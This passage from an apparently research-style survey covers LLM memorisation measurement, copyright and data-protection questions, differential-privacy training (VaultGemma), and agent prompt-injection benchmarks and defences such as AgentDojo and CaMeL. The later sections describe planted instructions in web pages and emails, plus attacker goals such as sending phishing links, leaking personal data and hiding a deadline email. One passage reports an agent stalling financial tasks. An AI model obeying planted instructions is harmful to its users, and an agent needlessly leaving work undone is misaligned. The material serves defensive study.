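At 10 tokens, the model reproduced 7.5% of the endings from its training data, and it reproduced unseen endings about 24% as often. Without the unseen endings as a control, the whole 7.5% would have been attributed to memorisation, although predictability alone could account for about a quarter of it. At 50 tokens, the model reproduced only one unseen ending, and that passage contained older text. This supports the usual 50-token standard.

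The comparison shares a weakness with the flawed membership benchmarks, because its candidates and controls come from different years. If the 2024 entries are harder to predict because their subjects are newer, they make poor controls, and predictability could explain more than a quarter of the 10-token matches. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that controls never match candidates perfectly and advise researchers to report how they chose their controls.

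Controls that contain older text cause the opposite error, making the test miss memorised passages. The researchers found 12 such controls among the 5,000. Most had very high scores, which raised the threshold. Removing all 12 increased the share of passages identified as memorised from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting, after subtracting the false-positive rate.

### Probability and the number of tries

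Checking only the most probable continuation misses a lot of memorised text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. When Llama 1 13B always picked the most probable token, its continuation of one passage differed slightly from the novel, so the usual test would count the passage as not extracted. But the exact text had a probability of 0.1431, so a user who sampled tokens according to their probabilities would get it about once in seven tries. The probability of getting either the exact text or one of two slightly different versions was at least 0.3579.

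Probabilistic extraction measures this probability instead of recording a simple success or failure. If a passage has probability p on each try, the chance of getting it at least once in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of reproducing the *Gatsby* passage at least once in 10 tries is 1 − 0.8569¹⁰, or 79%. The table gives the number of tries needed for a 95% chance, which is about 3/p when p, the chance on a single try, is small.

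| Probability per try | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 0.1431 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.00001 | About 300,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ |

A model's token probabilities give the chance that it will reproduce a passage exactly. The chance of a near-exact copy is harder to calculate, because a passage can have trillions of near-exact versions. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take about 100,000 samples per passage. The 2026 study instead used a modified beam search, which gives a minimum value for that total with about as much computation as 20 samples. For OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, 1.42% of passages had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being reproduced exactly. Allowing small differences raised this to 2.57%.

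Probabilities also make the matched comparison more informative. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token Wikipedia ending counts as memorised only if its probability is above 0.95, because many unseen endings are nearly as predictable. For a 50-token ending, the threshold is only about 1 in 112,000. After the false-positive rate is subtracted, the test identifies 2.64% of the 50-token endings as memorised but only 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though the model reproduces short endings far more often.

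### Memorised text that nobody could extract

Cooper and colleagues set out to measure how much of a particular book a model had memorised. They paired four books from Books3, which Meta used to train Llama 3.1, with newer books by the same authors. One pair was *The Hunger Games* and *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a 2025 novel in the same series. They scored overlapping 50-token passages throughout each book, giving the model the preceding 50 tokens each time. They set the threshold for memorisation at the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

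The researchers first had to remove quotations of older works from the newer books. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Book | Threshold | Share above threshold | Share 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
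| *The Hunger Games* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

A probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ can show memorisation. A passage of 50 tokens, each with a probability of 29%, has a total probability of about 10⁻²⁷. No passage of the newer novel's own prose scored higher than that, so a passage from *The Hunger Games* that does is unusually probable.

This evidence is weaker than the Wikipedia test because each threshold comes from a single control book. It has no false-positive rate, and a different book could give a different threshold. In an earlier comparison that Lemley and Cooper cite, the probabilities of unseen book text reached 10⁻¹⁶, so the last column of the table is safer. For *The Da Vinci Code*, that column corresponds to a threshold of 10⁻¹⁶, and more than half the book still exceeds it.

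Nobody could realistically extract most of this memorised text by sampling from the model. At 1,000 tries a second, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a text *extractably memorised* only if it passes the matched threshold and can be extracted in a realistic number of tries. With a limit of 100,000 tries per passage, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualifies, or 18.7% if up to five tokens may differ.

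The limit of 100,000 tries is only an illustration, and effort can be measured in other ways. Beam search can find some low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 tries. However, the test supplies the 50 tokens that precede each passage, so it is weak evidence of how much someone without the book could recover.

### Whether a model contains a copy

The distinction between memorised and extractable text matters in copyright law. If a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, the developer may have infringed copyright by creating the model, even if no user ever sees a line of the book. Everyone who downloads the weights makes another copy, so companies that publish their models could face larger claims than those that keep them private. Courts could also order a company to destroy the model.

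Two European courts reached opposite conclusions in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that the model behind ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that also appeared in ChatGPT's replies. The ruling was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper published their article in 2026. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the English High Court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The rulings do not necessarily conflict, because the courts applied different laws to different kinds of model and had different evidence. US courts had not yet decided the question.

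Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by how easily someone can extract it. US law requires a copy to be fixed in a form that is "sufficiently permanent or stable" for people to perceive or reproduce it. The form of storage does not matter, so a compressed music file is a copy of the song. But a system that could generate a work does not necessarily contain it. That depends on how much the user has to supply. Microsoft Word can produce every Harry Potter novel, but only if the user types it in.

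On this view, Llama 3.1 70B contains a copy of the first Harry Potter novel, because a short prompt from the opening produces nearly the whole book every time. It probably does not contain a copy of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, which the researchers could not extract even though it was also in the training data.

The hard cases are works that come out only once in hundreds or thousands of tries. Lemley and Cooper point out that if one reply in 1,000 reproduces the work because it was stored in the model, it is hard to explain why the other 999 were not stored too. But they also acknowledge that the memorised passage might have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each other reply only 1 in 100 million, in which case the model clearly treats the passage differently. They tentatively conclude that such a model contains the ingredients for the work but not a copy in the legal sense.

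The US Copyright Office took a broader view than Lemley and Cooper in 2025, arguing that weights are a fixed medium, so anything they contain is a fixed copy. That would cover much more memorised text, perhaps including passages that no one could extract. Haviv and colleagues, by contrast, want to keep memorisation separate from copyright. They argue that extraction depends too heavily on the prompt and on prior knowledge to show what the weights contain, and they compare extracting text to reconstructing an image from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a brain scan needs a second system to produce the picture, whereas the language model generates the text itself. This is a good answer to the claim that the text comes from somewhere else, provided researchers have used controls to rule out the prompt as its source.

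It does not settle whether text that nobody sees should matter legally. Lemley and Cooper agree with Haviv and colleagues that judging a model by its output would be better, but doubt that current US law allows it. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits the article discusses, though according to the article he had no clients as of July 2026.

The ease-of-extraction test has practical problems. Most of the memorised text from *The Da Vinci Code* would probably not count as a copy, since it would take far more than a few thousand tries to extract. But copying a substantial passage can be enough to infringe, so the part that is easy to extract could still make the developer liable. A new extraction method could also turn a lawful model into an infringing one, even if its weights stayed the same.

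A US court that finds the model contains a copy could still find no infringement. It might consider the copy too trivial to matter if nobody can practically extract it, or decide that the copy is fair use, the exception that two US district courts have applied to training language models.

### Whether a model is anonymous

EU data protection law raises a similar question about personal data. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and told authorities to assess each model separately. A model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in its training data, including by probabilistic methods, or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment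 must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If the model is not anonymous, data protection law can apply to the model itself as well as to its training.

This standard is closer to extractable memorisation than to memorisation in general. A detail that would take 10²¹ tries to extract is unlikely to be exposed by sampling, though a membership test might still reveal that it was in the training data. But the number of tries has to include those made by everyone who uses the model. If a suitable prompt reveals someone's address once in a million tries, ten million such prompts will almost certainly reveal it at least once.

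Personal details are also shorter than the passages in most extraction studies, but they can still be tested because a random phone number is much harder to guess than the end of a Wikipedia sentence. Suitable controls would be invented numbers in the same format. These should have low probabilities, so the threshold would be low too.

A matched comparison is much better at showing that a model has memorised something than at showing that it has not. Its false-positive rate limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorisation. But to call a model anonymous, a developer needs a limit on how often the comparison misses personal data that someone could extract, and it does not provide one.

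## Training with a mathematical privacy guarantee: VaultGemma

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the outcome of training. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for statistics on confidential data. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it had trained with differential privacy from the start. Unlike the Goldfish loss, differential privacy comes with a proof of its limit, which also holds for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

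### What epsilon and delta mean

Suppose a developer could train on a dataset D, or on a dataset D′ that differs from it in one record. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Training is differentially private if, for every set O of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in O) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in O) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped.

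Epsilon (ε), often called the privacy budget, limits how much a single record can change the probability of an outcome. With ε at 0.1, the record can make an outcome at most 1.1 times as likely. With ε at 2 the factor is 7.4, and at 10 it is about 22,000, so a smaller ε means more privacy. Delta (δ) allows for rare outcomes that break the ε limit. It must be tiny, because a procedure that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition. Developers commonly set it near one divided by the number of records.

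*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the rule that no later computation on the finished model can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the private data again. An attacker who downloads the weights and has unlimited computing power therefore faces the same limit as one who questions the model through a chat window.

### How the training works

In ordinary training, each update uses the average gradient of a batch of examples. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change the weights to predict that example better. The standard private method, DP-SGD, adds two operations, clipping and noise. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version:

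1. Pick a batch of examples at random.
2. Compute the gradient of each example separately.
3. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it if its length exceeds a limit C. With a limit of 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every number.
5. Update the weights with the result, and start again with a new batch.

For a batch of B examples with gradients gᵢ, the update uses

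noisy gradient = (1/B) × Σ clip(gᵢ) + (σ × C / B) × random noise

where the noise follows a bell curve and σ sets its strength. Clipping caps what one example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. Each update still leaks a little, so software called a privacy accountant works out the total loss over the whole run. In practice the developer chooses ε and δ first, and the accountant calculates how much noise they require.

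VaultGemma's σ was 0.614, which would be too little noise to hide an example well if that example were in every batch. Much of the protection comes from random selection, since any one example had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. Private training needs huge batches because, in the formula, the noise in the average shrinks as B grows. Google used batches of about 518,000 examples.

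### The limit on membership inference

A membership test is a computation on the finished model, so the definition applies to it directly. Let O be the set of models for which the test flags a particular text. If the text was in the training data, the chance of ending up in O is the test's true-positive rate. If it was not, the chance is the false-positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

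true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

When ε is 2 and the false-positive rate is 1%, no test can identify more than 7.4% of members. The table leaves out δ, which is too small to matter here.

| ε | Most members a test can find at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

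If a tenth of the tested texts are members, a test that reaches the 7.4% limit is correct for 45% of the texts it flags, well below the 95% that Jebreel and colleagues ask for.

The 7.4% limit holds for any attack, even on the most unusual text in the data. It is not directly comparable to the 3.8% of members that the plain reference ratio found at the same false-positive rate on OLMo 2 1B, which had no such protection, because that figure is an average over many documents for one attack.

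### What Google trained and how well it works

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on the same 13-trillion-token collection of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier Google model, Gemma 2 27B. Google split the collection into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy guarantee applies to each individual sequence, with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Google released the weights but not the training data. Outsiders can't confirm the guarantee from the weights alone, because it is a property of the training run, so they have to trust that Google trained the model as described.

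To test for memorisation, the team took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and compared the next 50 tokens it generated with the original text. The team found no exact copies and no near copies within a 10% edit distance. Every earlier Gemma model trained without a privacy guarantee had detectable memorisation. The result is consistent with VaultGemma's guarantee, but the test can miss text that the model stored and did not output, and a broad sample contains few of the widely copied passages that models memorise most readily.

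The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without a privacy guarantee, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion weights. Scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easier science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-C, harder science questions | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
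| PIQA, physical common sense | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA, social common sense | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not given |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA, factual questions | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. This slightly overstates the result, since GPT-2 was nearly six years old and scored higher than VaultGemma on three of the six benchmarks they share. GPT-2's ARC-C score looks suspiciously high compared with its ARC-E score, however. VaultGemma's ARC-C score is close to chance for four-option questions.

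The largest gap is in factual knowledge. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On AI topics, 43.2% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. On recent science topics, VaultGemma got 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2's 39.1%, although GPT-2 predates those articles and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. The checker's verdicts often differed from those of human judges, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the differences.

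VaultGemma appears to have had no larger successor by late 2026, and Ramesh and colleagues still used it that September as their example of private pretraining. Google has made more progress with the models behind its Android keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted data, which only approved programs running in secure hardware can process. Public logs list the approved programs, so outsiders can check the privacy guarantee, which they cannot do with VaultGemma. The keyboard models also became more accurate while using smaller privacy budgets.

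### A guarantee for one sequence does not protect a person

The main objection to VaultGemma's guarantee is that it protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens, while a person's private information may appear in many sequences. In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. Users want this for facts like the capital of France, but it also means the model can leak a widely shared phone number, because the training method cannot distinguish between the two.

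The guarantee weakens quickly when information is repeated. If information appears in k sequences, the general rule multiplies ε by k. With two sequences, VaultGemma's ε rises from 2 to 4, and a test might find 55% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. With four, ε rises to 8 and the limit is useless. These figures describe the worst case, which a guarantee has to cover, and the actual leak may be much smaller.

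Even a single document can exceed the unit that the guarantee protects. Google's software split long documents across several sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, though it sampled most fewer than three times. The guarantee treats every repeat as a separate record.

#### Protecting everything from one user

One option is user-level privacy, in which D and D′ differ in everything one person contributed, so a hundred messages from the same person count as one record. *Differentially Private Learning of Markov Chains* (2026) treats this as the natural goal for conversations and documents, because protecting each message separately can still leave exposed a pattern that runs through all of them.

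Sinha and McKenna agree that user-level privacy is better where the data has clear owners. A keyboard company can tell which phone a message came from, but nobody knows how many web pages concern a particular person. User-level privacy also protects only the data a person contributes, so it does not hide what many others write about them.

#### Protecting the secret itself

In *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025) deal with information shared across many examples by making each secret the unit of privacy protection. Their example is a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software but does not want one team's algorithms to reach another. The company lists its secrets, marks every file that contains each one, and decides how much the model may improve an outsider's chance of reconstructing each secret. An algorithm then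 limits how often training uses files containing the more sensitive secrets.

In their experiments, the method needed about an eighth of the noise and lowered test loss by about 7.5% compared with running DP-SGD on all the data. These gains come partly from a weaker guarantee, because the method does not hide that a secret exists. The method also depends on someone knowing what the secrets are and where they occur. Ganesh and colleagues call this perhaps the hardest part and did not test it. A company might be able to identify the secrets in its own code, but nobody could do this for the whole web.

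#### Private fine-tuning

Developers can also pretrain a model normally on public text and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data. This takes far less computing, and the sensitive data often has clear owners, such as patients or customers. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this method to a code-completion model. Developers can also use the fine-tuned model to generate synthetic records and share those instead of the originals. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, consider this the best way to produce private synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power.

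Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues argue that private fine-tuning does not protect the pretraining data, so calling the resulting model private creates a false sense of security. Google therefore suggests VaultGemma as a base for fine-tuning in fields such as healthcare and finance. Fine-tuning it privately would protect the data used in both stages, but the developer would start from a much weaker model.

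Private fine-tuning also produces less accurate models than ordinary fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles about AI products that did not exist when it was pretrained. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its claims about them were correct. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 37.7%, but private fine-tuning reached only 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8. At 8, the model had apparently learned no new facts, and the formal limit on membership inference was already too weak to be useful. An ε of 8 can still make it much harder to reconstruct a whole record, which is a more demanding attack than detecting whether the record was in the training data. Private fine-tuning is therefore better suited to teaching a model a style, such as that of a clinical letter, than to teaching it new facts.

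### Why universities rarely pretrain this way

Over 100,000 updates, VaultGemma's training processed about 53 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as Apertus 70B's, though VaultGemma has only a seventieth of the weights. At the speed of Hubble's 8B runs, this computation would take about 500,000 GPU hours, two and a half times that project's entire GPU-hour budget, not counting the extra work of clipping every gradient separately. The Swiss AI Initiative had enough computing power for such a run, but the resulting model would have performed roughly like GPT-2.

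Training a larger private model would take disproportionately more computing power. Ordinary training is compute-efficient at about 20 tokens per weight, whereas McKenna and colleagues put the best ratio for private training, with ε between 1 and 10, at 1,000 to 100,000. A model the size of Apertus 70B would need 70 trillion tokens at the lowest of these ratios and about 3,700 trillion at VaultGemma's. These are rough extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 778 million weights, though the predictions came within 1% of VaultGemma's final loss.

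Private training also makes good settings harder to find. Developers usually tune the learning rate on a small model and carry it over to a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the usual rules for this fail under differential privacy because the noise grows with the model's width while the useful signal does not. They propose corrected rules, but their language-model tests used GPT-2.

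Private training would also undermine much of what the Apertus team built the model for, because it suppresses whatever appears in only a few sequences. The effect would probably be worst in languages with little text online.

More computing power cannot fully make up for a shortage of data. With one sequence from each of 100 million people and ε at 1, McKenna and colleagues estimate that extra computation stops helping at about a three-thousandth of what VaultGemma used, with a model of 114 million weights. To improve the model further, a developer needs data from more people or has to accept a weaker privacy guarantee. Few universities have sensitive records from even a million people, so private fine-tuning is the more realistic choice for most of them.

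## Testing agents against hidden instructions: AgentDojo

Differential privacy protects training data, but not the emails and files that an agent opens while it works. Anyone who can email the user may be able to influence what the agent does with that material.

An agent works in a loop. The model reads the user's request and calls a tool, such as one that fetches a web page. The software around the model adds the page to the text the model has already read, and the model chooses its next step based on all of it. Suppose a user asks an agent for the oven temperature in an online bread recipe, and the page's author has added a line telling AI assistants to answer in rhyme. The agent may well comply, because the model cannot reliably tell that line from the user's request. If the agent can also send email or make payments, an attacker could plant a line requesting those actions instead.

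### Four simulated workplaces

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang et al., 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures how often agents follow planted instructions. All six researchers worked at ETH Zurich, including Florian Tramèr, who co-led the Swiss AI Initiative's security area. AgentDojo tests prompt injection, whereas HarmBench tests harmful requests from the user.

The benchmark simulates four workplaces. Each has a set of tools, a list of tasks a user might want done, and a list of goals an attacker might have. The security cases are all the possible pairs of a user task and an attacker goal from the same workplace.

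| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, cloud files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack, a workplace chat service | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Online banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases. A later version has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD* (2026), because the office environment now has 14 attacker goals instead of six. Some user tasks are as simple as counting a day's appointments, while others need up to 18 tool calls. In one, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague, Dora, to Slack and to look up her email address on her website. The attacker goals include sending a colleague a phishing link and booking the most expensive hotel in Paris.

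A program scores each run by checking what changed in the simulated workplace, such as whether money left the account. The researchers avoided using a second model as the judge, because a planted instruction that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They report three measures:

- *Usefulness without attack* is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
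- *Usefulness under attack* is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

The last measure means little without the first, because an agent that never does anything has an attack success rate of zero.

### The results in 2024

The researchers tested ten models with one standard planted message, changing only the attacker's goal. A selection:

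| Model | Usefulness without attack | Usefulness under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues do not find this very surprising, since a weak model often fails at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Command R+'s 1.0% attack success rate probably reflects this weakness rather than good security. Claude 3 Opus was an exception: it was nearly as useful as GPT-4o, but attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often.

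Attack success rates varied widely between cases. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 92% of the time in the Slack workplace, where the attacker controls much of what the agent reads. One travel goal, which required the agent to make the Paris booking and email out the user's personal details, never succeeded, often because the agent did only half of it.

The researchers tested simple defences on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after every tool call raised usefulness in the absence of attacks to 85.5%, but 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. The most effective defence was a tool filter, in which the model chooses the tools it needs before it reads any outside text and then loses access to the rest. An agent asked to summarise emails, for example, can read them but not send any. The filter cut attack success from roughly half to 7.5%. But in 17% of the security cases, the tools needed for the user's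 task are also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also fails when the agent cannot know in advance which tools it will need.

### Government tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, used AgentDojo for *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025. Its staff spent several days fixing bugs in the benchmark and adding more serious attack goals, such as running a program from an untrusted address and copying a user's files in bulk. They released these changes for others to use.

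CAISI then tested the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well on AgentDojo. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of the office cases. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of the office tasks to develop new attacks for this model, then tried them on the tasks they had held back. The best one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system in advance.

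A second experiment measured how much repeated tries help an attacker. Across five of the attacker's goals, the average success rate rose from 57% with one try to 80% with 25. If every try in every case had a 57% chance, 25 tries would almost always succeed, so the remaining 20% must be cases where the attack almost never works. A single average doesn't show this difference. CAISI also recommends reporting each goal separately because the harm differs so much. The success rate was low for stealing and deleting a user's largest files, but one such success would do far more harm than sending harmless emails.

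### Scores for the models of 2026

Few developers publish AgentDojo scores for their newest models, and the published scores vary widely. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of tasks without attack, more than any model in 2024, and that the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives an attack success rate of 33%, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two years earlier. xAI (2025) had reported rates of 5% and 1% for two versions of Grok 4.1. The newer card does not specify which attacks xAI used, so the higher rate may reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model.

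An attack success rate of zero also needs checking. In the tests for *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. The researchers inspected the runs and found that the model had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. To test it properly, they had to tell it to act without asking for clarification. This kind of caution does protect the user, but it also leaves work unfinished.

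Companies increasingly rely on other tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests, scoring too close to perfect for the tests to show further progress. That month, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gave results for a benchmark called IPI (indirect prompt injection), which measures the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

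| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a single attempt. The models' ranking is more informative than the exact rates, which depend on how good the benchmark's attacks are.

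OpenAI's next model appears to have done better, though on a different test. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions and 97.13% of indirect ones. About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded, and an agent that handles a busy inbox may read hundreds of messages a week.

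System cards, the documents that companies publish with new models, also report these tests, but in varying detail. In March 2026 VentureBeat reported that Anthropic gave attack success rates for four kinds of agent, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gave benchmark scores without separating kinds of agent or showing the effect of repeated attempts. Because of these differences, a buyer could not have compared the two companies' results directly.

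### Public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs contests in which anyone can attack commercial models for prize money. The UK AI Security Institute hosted one in 2025 that covered 22 models and 44 scenarios. The Decoder, a news site, reported that attacks succeeded 12.7% of the time on average and that every agent failed at least once in each of the four categories of harm. In a selected subset of the attacks, 20% to 60% caused a violation with one attempt, depending on the model, and nearly all succeeded within ten.

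*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a later contest that dealt only with indirect prompt injection, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. Unlike AgentDojo, the contest included agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. It also usually required the attack to stay hidden. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would see an ordinary reply and miss the deadline.

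Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and capability was only weakly related to robustness. These rates depend on what counts as an attempt, because participants could try an attack, look at the reply, and submit the attack for judging only if it seemed promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging. The scenarios and rules also differed from those of 2025, so the lower rates do not show that agents had become safer.

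The contest mostly favoured the attackers, who could read the conversation up to the point where their text was inserted and knew exactly which action they had to cause. But they had only one turn, so they could not build on the agent's response. Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks of this kind, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

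After the contest, the organisers tried successful attacks on other models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that had worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. Some families of attack worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios, which suggests that models from different companies share weaknesses.

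OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios, and Javier Rando, who had worked on Apertus's training data, was one of Anthropic's co-authors. Each participating company receives the attacks on its own models and can use them directly in later training. Academic groups get less, because the organisers published the testing software and 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen but share the full collection only with the British and American government institutes.

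### CaMeL: limiting what a fooled model can do

All these tests measure how often a model is fooled, and even the best rates are above zero. In 2025 researchers from Google and ETH Zurich, led by AgentDojo's first author, Edoardo Debenedetti, proposed a defence that assumes some attacks will fool the model. They called it CaMeL, for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It takes the idea behind the tool filter much further by separating the trusted request from everything the agent reads later. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the parts, which work as follows when a user asks the agent to send Monday's minutes to Dora at the address on her website:

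1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. It will find the minutes, fetch Dora's page, extract an address and send the minutes there.
2. A second model reads the page and returns the address. It cannot call any tools or give the planning model instructions.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every piece of data with its source and with who may read it.
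4. Before each tool call, the software checks these labels against a set of rules and allows or denies the call.

If Dora's page contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step that deletes files. A false address on the page is harder to stop because the program needs to get an address from that page. But if the minutes are labelled as restricted to company staff, the software can refuse to send them to an outsider, whatever the second model returned.

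*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Unlike training a model to ignore planted text, CaMeL does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so new wording alone should not defeat it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, points out that outside text can still determine which branch of a plan an agent follows. If the plan is to pay an invoice marked "approved" and query any other, whoever writes the invoice can choose between those two actions but cannot add a third. CaMeL also cannot ensure that the information an agent reads is true. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that isolating tools would not help if a hotel's listing persuaded the model to recommend that hotel every time.

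*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL as only slightly reducing an agent's usefulness, with "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo. That is encouraging, but many of AgentDojo's tasks suit a defence that plans ahead. A request to deal with whatever came in overnight suits it badly, because the agent has to read the messages before it can decide what to do. Somebody also has to write the rules, which will block legitimate actions if they are strict and let private data out if they are loose. CaMeL therefore looks most useful for agents that do a narrow range of predictable jobs, where an organisation can work out the rules once.

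### Why fixed tests flatter defences

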